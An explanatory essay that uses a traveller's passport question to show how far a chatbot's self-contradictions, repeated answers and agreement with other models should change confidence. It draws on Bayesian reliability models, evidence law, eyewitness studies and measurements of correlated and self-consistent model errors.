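The two answers cancel because both models treat yes and no alike, but real sources often lean one way. An earlier paper, Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, gives a source two separate probabilities, one for reporting a claim when it is true and one for reporting it when it is false. Suppose a cautious chatbot answers yes 95% of the time when the six-month rule exists and 40% of the time when it doesn't. One yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and one no has a ratio of 0.05/0.60, or 1/12. Together they lower the traveller's confidence that the rule exists from 0.5 to about 0.17, because a no is stronger evidence than a yes when the chatbot leans towards yes.

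The models give different verdicts on the chatbot because a contradiction rules out a perfect source, and the only alternative in Bovens and Hartmann's model is a source that answers at random. The graded model allows many other levels of reliability. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict itself in 32% of pairs of answers to a yes-or-no question. One that is right 95% of the time will do so in 9.5% of pairs. Since even a good source will sometimes contradict itself if it is imperfect, a single contradiction is fairly weak evidence against it. The graded model's verdict is more sensible for an AI advisor.

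However, it also relies on an idealized assumption that each answer is independent and has the same chance of being right. It therefore leaves out self-consistent errors, which asking twice would not reveal.

### Answers alone cannot establish reliability

Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test whether enough answers would reveal a source's true reliability to someone who lowers her estimate of it after a contradiction, as a chatbot user might. Their simulated hearers received ten reports on one claim from one source and revised their opinions of both the claim and the source after each report. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1, and they also varied the base rate (how often such claims are true). They ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. For comparison, they included a hearer whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66.

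The hearers who revised their trust were hardly more accurate than the one who didn't. None of them coped with a source that was usually wrong, because they started out mildly trusting and consistently false reports look just like consistently true ones. Knowing the base rate helped Olsson's hearer estimate the source's reliability, especially when the base rate was extreme, but it improved her beliefs about the claim much less. With very reliable sources and extreme base rates, it made those beliefs worse, because she gave her expectations so much weight that she nearly ignored the reports.

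The researchers conclude that neither model solves the problem of learning a source's reliability from its reports without a record of past success. They also argue that joint updating isn't learning at all, because it gives the same result whether the reports arrive one at a time or all together. That seems too strong, because in the graded model the contradiction affects how much later answers count. A third answer of yes would raise the traveller's confidence from 0.5 to 0.71, but it would have raised it to 0.8 without the contradiction.

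But they are right that her starting opinion of the chatbot will keep affecting her conclusion, however many times she asks. If she asked a thousand times and got 800 yeses, the rule might exist and the chatbot be right 80% of the time, or the rule might not exist and the chatbot be right 20% of the time. Both possibilities fit the answers equally well, and only her prior trust favours the first. She needs answers that have been checked. Manufacturers know how reliable a pregnancy test is because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant.

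### "False in one thing, false in everything"

So far the contradiction has affected only the chatbot's answers about entry rules, but the traveller may also have asked it about vaccinations, train times and a recipe. An old legal maxim for this situation is *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, English courts required juries to presume that a witness who had lied about one matter was unreliable about the rest. By the early nineteenth century, the courts allowed juries to presume this but no longer required it, and in 1809 Lord Ellenborough observed that someone who had sworn falsely to one fact might still feel bound by an oath later.

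American judges have disagreed about the maxim ever since. In *Parsons v. Huff*, a Maine case of 1856, the court held that a witness may be "true as to one fact, false as to another", and that the jury must decide how far to believe each statement. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence, called the maxim worthless. Federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote in 2007 that it rested on "primitive psychology", since witnesses fumble and exaggerate all the time and few trials would reach a verdict if each slip discredited a witness's whole testimony. In 2013, another federal appeals court ruled that immigration judges who disbelieve one claim may treat that as a reason to disbelieve another.

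Courts that keep the maxim generally reserve it for deliberate falsehood. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) draws a distinction between expertise and trustworthiness that supports this limit. Expertise is the capacity to give accurate information, and it varies by subject. A carpenter knows about wood and may know nothing about neurosurgery. Trustworthiness is the intention to give accurate information. A carpenter with surplus timber to sell may misdescribe it despite knowing better. A lie is evidence about a witness's intentions, which carry over from one subject to the next, while a mistake is mostly evidence about one piece of his knowledge. A chatbot's contradiction gives no particular reason to suspect a lie, so the best argument for the maxim doesn't apply to it.

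The law also has a rule about what a contradiction is evidence of. Until recently, when a witness in a US federal court contradicted something he had said earlier, the jury could usually treat the earlier statement only as a reason to doubt him. It counted as proof of the facts only if he had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) removed that restriction with an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2026. A jury may now use any earlier inconsistent statement as evidence of what happened, provided that the witness testifies and the lawyers can cross-examine him about it. (Judges can still exclude a statement on other grounds, such as unfair prejudice.)

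The traveller's example shows what was odd about the old instruction. If she used the "no" only to lower her opinion of the chatbot, she would be left with a "yes" from a source she now considers 71% reliable, and a credence of 0.71. But the "no" is also evidence about the passport rule, and counting it fully lowers her credence to 0.5. She could easily make the same mistake without a judge's instruction, by thinking that the chatbot is a bit less dependable than it seemed but still answered "yes".

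The reasons for the amendment apply less well to chatbots. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which proposed it, relied on the witness being in court, where jurors can watch him deny the inconsistency or try to explain it away. *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* summarises another federal rule, which normally gives him the chance to explain or deny the earlier statement before the other side brings in outside evidence of it. A chatbot with no access to the earlier conversation can't explain why it answered no there and can only generate a plausible reason.

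In the same report, the committee remarked that "a machine cannot be cross-examined". It sought public comment on a new rule that would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. Like the simulations, the proposal suggests seeking evidence of reliability from outside the answers themselves.

### What eyewitness research found

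Lawyers and jurors tend to follow the maxim. Potential jurors in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) rated contradicting an earlier statement as the strongest sign that a witness was inaccurate. According to *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, police officers and lawyers also take inconsistency as a sign that the whole testimony is inaccurate.

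Psychologists have tested this belief with staged events, where they know what really happened. Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013), in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception*, describe a series of such experiments. Witnesses watched a filmed crime or a live event and answered questions within half an hour, then again up to two weeks later. The researchers sorted each statement by whether the witness had repeated it, dropped it, added it or contradicted it. In one of the experiments, from 2006, the accuracy rates were:

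| Type of statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same in both interviews | 95% |
| Given only in the first interview | 93% |
| Given only in the second interview | 87% |
| Contradicted between interviews | 49% |

At most one of two contradictory statements can be true, so the highest possible score for the last group was 50%. The actual score of 49% means that one of the two was almost always right, but someone who knew only that they conflicted would have about an even chance of picking it. Both models lead to nearly the same conclusion for the traveller. The high scores for dropped and added details show that an omission is a much weaker sign of error than a contradiction.

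But when the researchers compared whole witnesses, those who contradicted themselves often were almost as accurate overall as those who seldom did. The correlations between inconsistency and inaccuracy were mostly between 0 and 0.35, and even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. In the 1999 study, researchers interviewed witnesses to a filmed robbery twice, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in their accuracy. Accuracy on one aspect of the robbery, such as the robber's appearance, also didn't predict accuracy on others, such as what the bystanders did.

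Fisher and colleagues suggest that this happens because people process the parts of a complex event almost independently. A witness may have seen the robber's face badly and the gun well. If she first describes the robber as clean-shaven and later as bearded, a lawyer has good reason to attack her description of his face but hardly any to attack her description of the gun. The chapter *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) likewise contrasts a cognitive explanation of inconsistency with the legal one.

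But in laboratory tests where people recalled pictures or objects, those who were more inconsistent were also less accurate on the items they recalled consistently. The correlations were about −0.2 to −0.3 after the researchers excluded outliers. One likely reason is that some people report even faint memories, which makes them inconsistent and less accurate on everything. A chatbot that guesses when it should admit uncertainty could have the same weakness, so the eyewitness results don't rule out that a contradiction on one topic is a reason to doubt its answers on others.

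### When to discount the topic and when to discount the advisor

How far distrust should spread depends on how likely it is that the two topics share a cause of error. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 30% chance that one level of reliability governs the chatbot's answers on both passports and recipes, and a 70% chance that the two are unrelated. She starts at 0.8 for each. After the contradiction, her estimate for recipes should be

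$$0.3 \times \tfrac{5}{7} + 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.77$$

For visa rules in the same country, she might put the chance of a shared level at 90%, which gives 0.72. Neither drop is large, because one contradiction was weak evidence. The maxim amounts to setting the chance of a shared level at 100% for every topic and treating a single error as decisive.

Lowering confidence only on the affected topic is better when the contradiction probably has a cause specific to that topic, such as how little has been written about a small country's entry rules, or when the chatbot's answers on the other topic have been checked and are mostly right. The topic should be defined by the cause of the error, not by subject heading. If the chatbot also advised the traveller to pay for an urgent passport renewal, that advice depends on the disputed rule and is no better supported than the "yes" answer.

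It makes more sense to discount everything the advisor says when the likely cause affects all of its output, such as a high temperature setting or a faulty update. Contradictions on several unrelated topics suggest a cause of this kind. So does a contradiction on something very easy, such as whether Paris is in France, because a shortage of information about the topic can't explain it. Some causes affect several subjects but not all. If the no came from an out-of-date web page, the traveller should be more careful with the chatbot's answers about visa fees and baggage limits, which also change often, but she has no new reason to doubt what it told her about Spanish verbs.

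## How much is gained by asking the same model again?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who doubts a story in the morning paper and buys several more copies to check it. *Private language argument* explains that Wittgenstein was comparing the man to someone who checks a translation in a dictionary that exists only in his imagination. Wittgenstein thought that justifying a claim requires appealing to something independent of it, and the extra copies aren't independent because they all came off the same press.

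The traveller who asks her chatbot ten times is in a slightly better position than the man buying copies of the same newspaper, because the chatbot's answers vary. If careless printers had dropped the word "not" from some copies, buying ten would help the man find out what the reporter had written, but not whether the reporter had the facts right. Similarly, asking a chatbot again can correct for the luck of sampling, but not for what the model learned wrongly in training. How much the traveller gains depends on how many of the chatbot's errors come from sampling rather than training.

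### Ten answers are not ten witnesses

Suppose she ignores that distinction and treats her ten answers as ten independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time. Every yes multiplies her odds by 4 and every no divides them by 4. If she starts at even odds, eight yeses and two noes leave her at

$$4^{8-2} = 4^6 = 4096 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a credence of 0.9998. Few people would bet at four thousand to one on a chatbot that had just contradicted itself.

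The chatbot's overall accuracy could be 80% because it is always right on four questions in five and always wrong on the rest. In that case, ten yeses to the same question would be no stronger evidence than one. It is therefore a mistake to assume that the chatbot has an 80% chance of being right on every question, each time she asks.

The perfect-or-random model from the previous section errs the other way. If the chatbot gives both answers, it must be random, so an eight-to-two split is no more informative than five to five. But if she began with an 80% chance that the chatbot was perfect, ten yeses would give her odds of 4,097 to 1, because a coin rarely lands the same way ten times. Changing just one of those answers to no would return her to even odds.

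A better model has to allow for errors that repeated answers share. Madsen and colleagues give the example of several doctors who agree on a diagnosis but turn out to have attended the same low-standard medical course. Their agreement should count for less than it seemed to, and participants in the experiments trusted sources less when they learned of a shared background like this. Ten answers from one model have much more in common than the doctors do.

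### Three kinds of question

Suppose that the questions people ask the chatbot about entry rules fall into three kinds:

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Chance that each answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.80 | 95% |
| The model is unsettled | 0.12 | 50% |
| The model is misled | 0.08 | 5% |

For example, the model might be misled by the hundreds of travel sites that repeat the six-month rule, and give that rule for a country that has never had it. For a given kind of question, the model's answers are independent of each other, but the traveller can't tell which kind hers is. The weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real chatbot.

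A single answer is right with probability

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.12 \times 0.50 + 0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.824,$$

so one yes takes her from 0.5 to about 0.82. For a particular sequence of ten answers with $k$ yeses, the probabilities are

$$P(k \mid \text{rule}) = 0.80\,(0.95)^{k}(0.05)^{10-k} + 0.12\,(0.5)^{10} + 0.08\,(0.05)^{k}(0.95)^{10-k}$$

$$P(k \mid \text{no rule}) = 0.80\,(0.05)^{k}(0.95)^{10-k} + 0.12\,(0.5)^{10} + 0.08\,(0.95)^{k}(0.05)^{10-k}$$

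With eight yeses, the first line comes to about 0.00144, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model knows the answer. The second comes to 0.00025, split about evenly between an unsettled model and a misled one. Her credence is 0.00144 / (0.00144 + 0.00025), or 0.85. The other splits work the same way:

| Answers | Credence in "yes" | Chance that the model is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.82 | 12% |
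| Ten yeses | 0.91 | under 0.1% |
| Nine to one | 0.91 | 1% |
| Eight to two | 0.85 | 14% |
| Seven to three | 0.60 | 75% |
| Six to four | 0.51 | 98% |

The eight-to-two split leaves the traveller more confident than she was after her first yes, even though the chatbot has contradicted itself twice. Someone who knows that the chatbot is right 82% of the time has already allowed for its average inconsistency, because that figure includes unlucky answers and questions on which its answers vary. Her confidence should rise or fall depending on whether her question turned out better or worse than average. Two noes in ten are a little better than average, and three are a good deal worse. Someone who had wrongly assumed that the chatbot always gives the same answer would have to revise her view more.

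The drop from 0.85 to 0.60 comes from a single answer. On a question the model knows, a no is 19 times less likely than a yes, so changing one yes to a no makes the sequence 19 times less probable. An unsettled model produces every sequence equally often. At eight to two, "the model knows" is still the better explanation, but at seven to three it is much the worse one. The drop is this steep only because the example has no questions between 50% and 95%. Real questions surely fill that gap, which would make the curve smoother, but a traveller should still react much more to a third no than to the first.

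Ten yeses get her only to 0.91, and further yeses hardly help. As the run of yeses grows, the unsettled explanation drops out, which leaves two explanations that fit equally well. Either the model knows that the rule exists, or it has been misled into thinking so. Her odds therefore approach the ratio of those two weights:

$$\frac{0.80}{0.08} = 10 \text{ to } 1, \quad \text{a credence of } \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.909.$$

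A thousand yeses from the same model would leave her at the same probability. If she had started with odds of 1 to 9 in favor of the rule because of a good guidebook, they would raise her odds only to 10 to 9, a probability of about 0.53.

The ceiling exists because the example includes questions on which the model is nearly always wrong. The graded model from the previous section includes almost none of these, so it gives a credence of 0.94 for the eight-to-two split and 0.997 for ten yeses. Whether the example or the graded model is more realistic depends on how common self-consistent errors are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that on 28% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed and at most 30% were right. Experts wrote these questions to be hard, and some have doubtful answer keys, so the figure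 for passport rules should be much lower. But it is well above zero, and better models may not bring it down. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), larger models make far fewer errors that change from one sample to the next, but their self-consistent errors are as common or more so. If that holds, asking again will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

The other assumption, that answers are independent once the kind of question is fixed, has held up fairly well. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They took batches of repeated answers in which the majority was wrong. For each batch, they used other batches of answers to the same question to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer, then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. For five open models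 on two sets of hard questions, the simulation reproduced all of the observed agreement, overshooting by up to 6% mainly because there were few batches to estimate from. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions, but only 59% to 78% on competition mathematics.

The GPT-4.1 answers came from Ding's data, which 53 people collected with prompts they wrote themselves. Different prompts may have pushed the model towards different answers. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's preferences vary between batches, the variation was more than large enough to account for the gap in mathematics. If prompts do have this effect, the traveller would learn slightly more by rewording her question between attempts than by pasting in the same question ten times.

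In the three-kinds model, one answer is right 82.4% of the time. If she asks three times and follows the majority, she is right 85.5% of the time, and asking ten times raises that to 86.0%. By comparison, ten independent witnesses who are each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority 98% of the time. Asking three times is worthwhile, but the next seven answers barely improve her accuracy. They do help her recognise an unsettled question, which is useful only if she will act differently when she finds one.

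### When an outside check is worth its cost

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer would cost the traveller 100, in whatever units she likes, and that checking with an outside source costs 5 and settles the matter. With credence $c$ in the answer, acting unchecked has an expected cost of $100(1-c)$. That is less than 5 only if

$$c > 0.95.$$

Asking again can't get her there, because repetition can't take her above 0.91. The expected cost of acting unchecked is 17.6 after one yes and still 9.1 after ten. She should check no matter what the chatbot answers, and asking it nine more times first would be wasted effort, because no result would change what she does next.

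This conclusion is sensitive to the weights. If the model were misled on 4% of questions and knew the answer to 84%, the ceiling would be 21/22, or 0.955, and ten yeses would just about justify acting without a check. But the traveller doesn't know the weights to within a few percentage points, which is a reason to pay the 5 for a check.

Asking again becomes worthwhile when checking is burdensome. Suppose the only way to check is to queue at a consulate, which counts as a loss of 12. Acting on a single answer instead leads to an average loss of 17.6. If she asks ten times, acts when at least nine answers agree and queues otherwise, her average loss falls to 9.8. The chatbot's inconsistency helps her here by showing which questions are worth checking at the consulate.

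Her two possible mistakes may also differ in cost. Being refused boarding might cost 100, while renewing a passport unnecessarily might cost only 20. After a single yes, renewing without a check has an expected cost of 0.176 × 20, or about 3.5, which is less than the 5 that a check costs. After a single no, relying on the answer has an expected cost of 17.6, so she should check. An equally reliable answer from the same chatbot can therefore be good enough to act on when it advises caution but not when it says caution is unnecessary.

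### Asking a different model

A second opinion from another company's chatbot is less independent than its separate training might suggest. The largest test of this is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects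 them.

Those models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones share errors too. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 of the science questions. Both models were wrong on 14, and they gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those. About 5 matches would be expected just from each model's general tendency to pick particular options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which is too few to rule out chance.

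For the passport question, though, these percentages are the wrong ones to look at. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. The traveller needs to know how often both models are wrong together, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the models' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

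Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this correlation on test questions for both of the traveller's options. Between repeated answers from the single best model it was 0.80, and between different models of similar accuracy it was 0.42. If both of her chatbots are wrong 17.6% of the time, as in the three-kinds model, the formula gives:

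| Source of the second answer | Error correlation | Credence after two yeses | Share of the first answer's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.80 | 0.84 | 16% |
| A different model | 0.42 | 0.89 | 48% |
| An independent source | 0 | 0.96 | 82% |

So a different model is a much better second opinion than the same one, and contradicts about three times as many of the first answer's errors. It still doesn't bring her to 0.95, which only the independent source does. (In the three-kinds model, the correlation between repeats comes to only about 0.5, so Chen's measurement suggests that the example was generous to repetition.)

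More models don't help as much as one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts $k$ votes with an average error correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

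The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. No number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time (the match with the ceiling of 10/11 is a coincidence), whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. With Chen's correlation of 0.80, ten answers from one model are worth 1.2 independent ones.

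Chen's main result is that correlations between pairs of models underestimate how often a whole group fails together. In one test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Chen explains the excess with a statistical model in which every chatbot fails on a fixed share of questions and errors on the rest are independent. That fixed share is a "misled" category for the whole market. It limits how strongly agreement between chatbots can support an answer, just as the smaller category limits the support from agreement within a single chatbot.

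Such questions are likely to come up with entry rules, because all the models were trained on the same travel advice. The nearest evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

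A traveller who knows which chatbot is best on her topic therefore shouldn't let weaker ones outvote it, but their disagreement is still a useful warning. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared taking ten answers from one small model with taking two from each of five. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The mixed group did better on average on all ten of their main tasks. On short factual questions, comparing models raised the figure from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are old models, and 58% is only slightly better than guessing. But the method helped most where it was most needed, on answers that one model repeated confidently. When those answers were wrong,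 the other models tended to contradict them.

Comparing two chatbots' answers works best when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so that models that don't know the answer give different wrong ones. The traveller can ask both chatbots how long her passport must be valid, without mentioning six months. That gives them more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question would. It won't help if both have picked up "six months" from the same travel sites.

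If she can choose the second model, she should care more about its accuracy than about who made it. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts. That share varied much more among individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than it did with family.

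### Looking it up

An official page is a different sort of second source. Suppose the destination's immigration authority publishes its passport rule, and the traveller finds and reads it correctly 99% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the chatbot's. The page then has a likelihood ratio of 99, which outweighs any number of repeated answers from the chatbot, whether it confirms or contradicts them. If ten yeses from the chatbot have given her odds of 10 to 1 that the rule exists, reading on the page that there is no such rule lowers them to about 1 to 10, while reading that there is one raises them to nearly 1,000 to 1.

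The authority makes the rule, so its page is much more reliable than anyone else's report of it. The UK government's page on Vanuatu is a careful report of another country's rules, but it could be out of date. For an expensive trip, checking with the authority or the embassy as well may be worthwhile.

A chatbot that searches the web can make this check quicker by finding the page, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends grounding answers in sources this way, or using a better model, over relying on consensus. But if two chatbots read the same out-of-date page, their agreement is no better evidence than the page alone. When a chatbot gives a link, the traveller should open it and make sure the page is official, current and about her nationality. That takes a minute or two, probably less time than asking the question nine more times.

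There is no such page for many questions, like whether she should take the trip at all or whether a certain neighbourhood would suit her. For those, a different model may be the best check she can easily get, but a person who has been there will usually be a better one.

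## How well does inconsistency predict error in current models?

In the three-kinds model, a seven-to-three split was a strong warning, while ten matching answers gave only limited reassurance. But the weights behind those results were illustrative. Measurements of real AI models mostly support treating a split as a warning, but how much reassurance agreement gives depends heavily on the model and the questions.

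### Majority voting and semantic entropy

Researchers first used repeated answers to get better ones. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting. A model writes out its reasoning on a problem several times, and the user ignores the reasoning and takes the most common final answer. The hope is that correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer while mistakes scatter. According to Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, this raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points in the original tests. (Researchers usually call the method self-consistency, which is a confusing name here, because a self-consistent error is exactly the kind that voting can't fix.)

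If mistakes scatter, then scattered answers are a sign of a mistake. The scatter is easy to measure for yes-or-no questions but harder for free text, where two answers can use different words for the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, solves this by first grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the score is

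$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g.$$

Suppose the traveller asks how long her passport must be valid. She gets "six months" five times, "half a year" three times and "the length of your stay" twice. Those are three wordings but only two meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and an even split between two meanings would score 0.69. (The full method weights the groups using the model's own token probabilities, which ordinary users can't see.)

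Researchers usually measure how well a score like this warns of errors by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect warning gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so the traveller can't learn from it how likely an answer is to be wrong when there was no warning.

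### Inconsistent runs are wrong more often

Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, for a total of 8,000 runs. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025. Each question required combining facts from two documents. The models worked as agents, which can take several steps on their own. They could search a small collection of texts, open documents and submit an answer. For each question, Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model took in its ten runs.

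| Model | Correct with at most two sequences | Correct with four or more | AUROC | Correct in a single run | Correct when three runs gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 41% | 0.78 | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 53% | 0.69 | 80% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 60% | 0.62 | 82% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 65% | 0.71 | 74% | 87% |

The AUROC figures are probably a little flattering, because Mehta chose the best-performing measure of inconsistency for each model using the same questions.

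The last column is closest to the traveller's situation, because a chatbot user usually sees answers rather than action sequences, and two runs can reach the same answer by different routes. For three of the models, three matching answers were clearly more reliable than one, though they occurred on only 54% to 62% of questions. On the remaining questions, the figures imply that a single answer was right about 71% of the time for Claude and 58% for Llama. For Gemini, three matching answers were hardly more reliable than one, even though inconsistency in its actions gave the best warning of error.

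Difficulty could explain the link, because a hard question may make a model both vary its answers and get them wrong. Mehta sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right. On the 132 easy ones, consistent runs were still more accurate than inconsistent ones, by 17 points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5. Claude showed no gap, since it got over 90% right whether or not its runs were consistent. On the 32 medium questions, all four models showed a gap, of 6 to 34 points, but one of the groups compared contained only six questions. Difficulty seems to account for much of the link, but not all of it. The traveller often won't know how hard her question is for a chatbot, so inconsistency would be useful to her even if difficulty explained the whole link.

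On the 36 hard questions, however, consistent runs at first scored as less accurate than inconsistent ones for three of the four models. The cause turned out to be the scoring software, which required an exact match with the reference answer and so marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". One annotator reviewed the consistent answers marked wrong and judged about 30% of them to be right. The rest were real mistakes that the models had made consistently. Under more lenient scoring, consistent runs were 9 to 16 points more accurate than inconsistent ones across all four models.

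### Strong models repeat many of their errors

In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it took at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% of Llama 3.1's. The scoring problem probably inflates these figures somewhat. In the same data, the share was about 46% for GPT-5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude made fewer errors than Llama, but a larger share of them came with little inconsistency to warn the user.

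*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found even more consistency. Ku asked eight models each of the 77 questions on the April 2025 law school admission test five times. The test came out after the models' training data ended. The six strongest models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions. Ku writes that their few errors were identical in all five samples, so a majority vote could not correct them.

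Ku's own figures are less clear-cut. The six models got 17 first answers wrong between them, and voting corrected five. On a larger set of 1,037 older questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 or so wrong first answers and made no right answers wrong. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on about 962 of these questions. Only about ten errors remained after voting, so at most 1% of the matching answers were wrong, compared with 2.7% of first answers overall. The 18 corrected errors all came from the 75 or so questions where its answers differed, so at least 24% of first answers to those questions were wrong. Agreement was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, and disagreement was a very useful warning, though these older questions may have been in the training data.

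The earlier finding that self-consistent errors don't become rarer in larger models comes from *Too Consistent to Detect*, which compared models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, all from 2024. It counted an error as self-consistent only if fifteen sampled answers and the model's top-choice answer all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because an error repeated every time has an entropy of zero. The finding about size is more informative, but it compares models within one generation. It can't hold for every later model on every test, since GPT-5 had only about ten errors left in a thousand questions after voting.

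Two newer models did worse on questions about finance. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on professional exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions of each alteration, so their results are mostly about rewording inconsistency. They counted answers as consistent if the answers scored at least 0.8, where 1 means every version got the same answer.

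| | Right | Wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Varied answers | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |
| All answers | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Varied answers were wrong about six times as often as consistent ones, but 60% of errors were consistent. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Requiring perfect consistency reduced consistent errors only from 5.2% to 5.05% of all cases.

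Models also often repeat errors that could hurt someone. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 radiology questions. It sampled each answer repeatedly and scored its stability, with 100 meaning that the answer never changed. The average was 95 for right answers and 88 for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. About two thirds of those harmful errors had a stability of at least 80. Majority voting changed the results by less than a percentage point. Giving the models a clinician's explanation of the relevant facts cut harmful errors from 12.0% of answers to 2.6%, but the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations.

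Not every repeated error comes from a false belief, though. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents for each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to be wrong on the second version if it had been wrong on the first. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of the models' errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation. But a mixture of easy and hard questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has no false beliefs, but has a 2% chance of error on nine questions in ten and guesses at random, with a 50% chance of error, on the tenth. It would be about eight times as likely to be wrong on the second version if it had been wrong on the first.

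### Why the warning survives and the reassurance weakens

The finance results show how consistency can be informative in one direction and much less so in the other. Varied answers accompanied 39.8% of the errors but only 7.5% of the right answers. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio for error:

$$\frac{P(\text{varied} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{varied} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{0.398}{0.0745} \approx 5.3, \qquad \frac{P(\text{consistent} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{consistent} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{0.602}{0.925} \approx 0.65.$$

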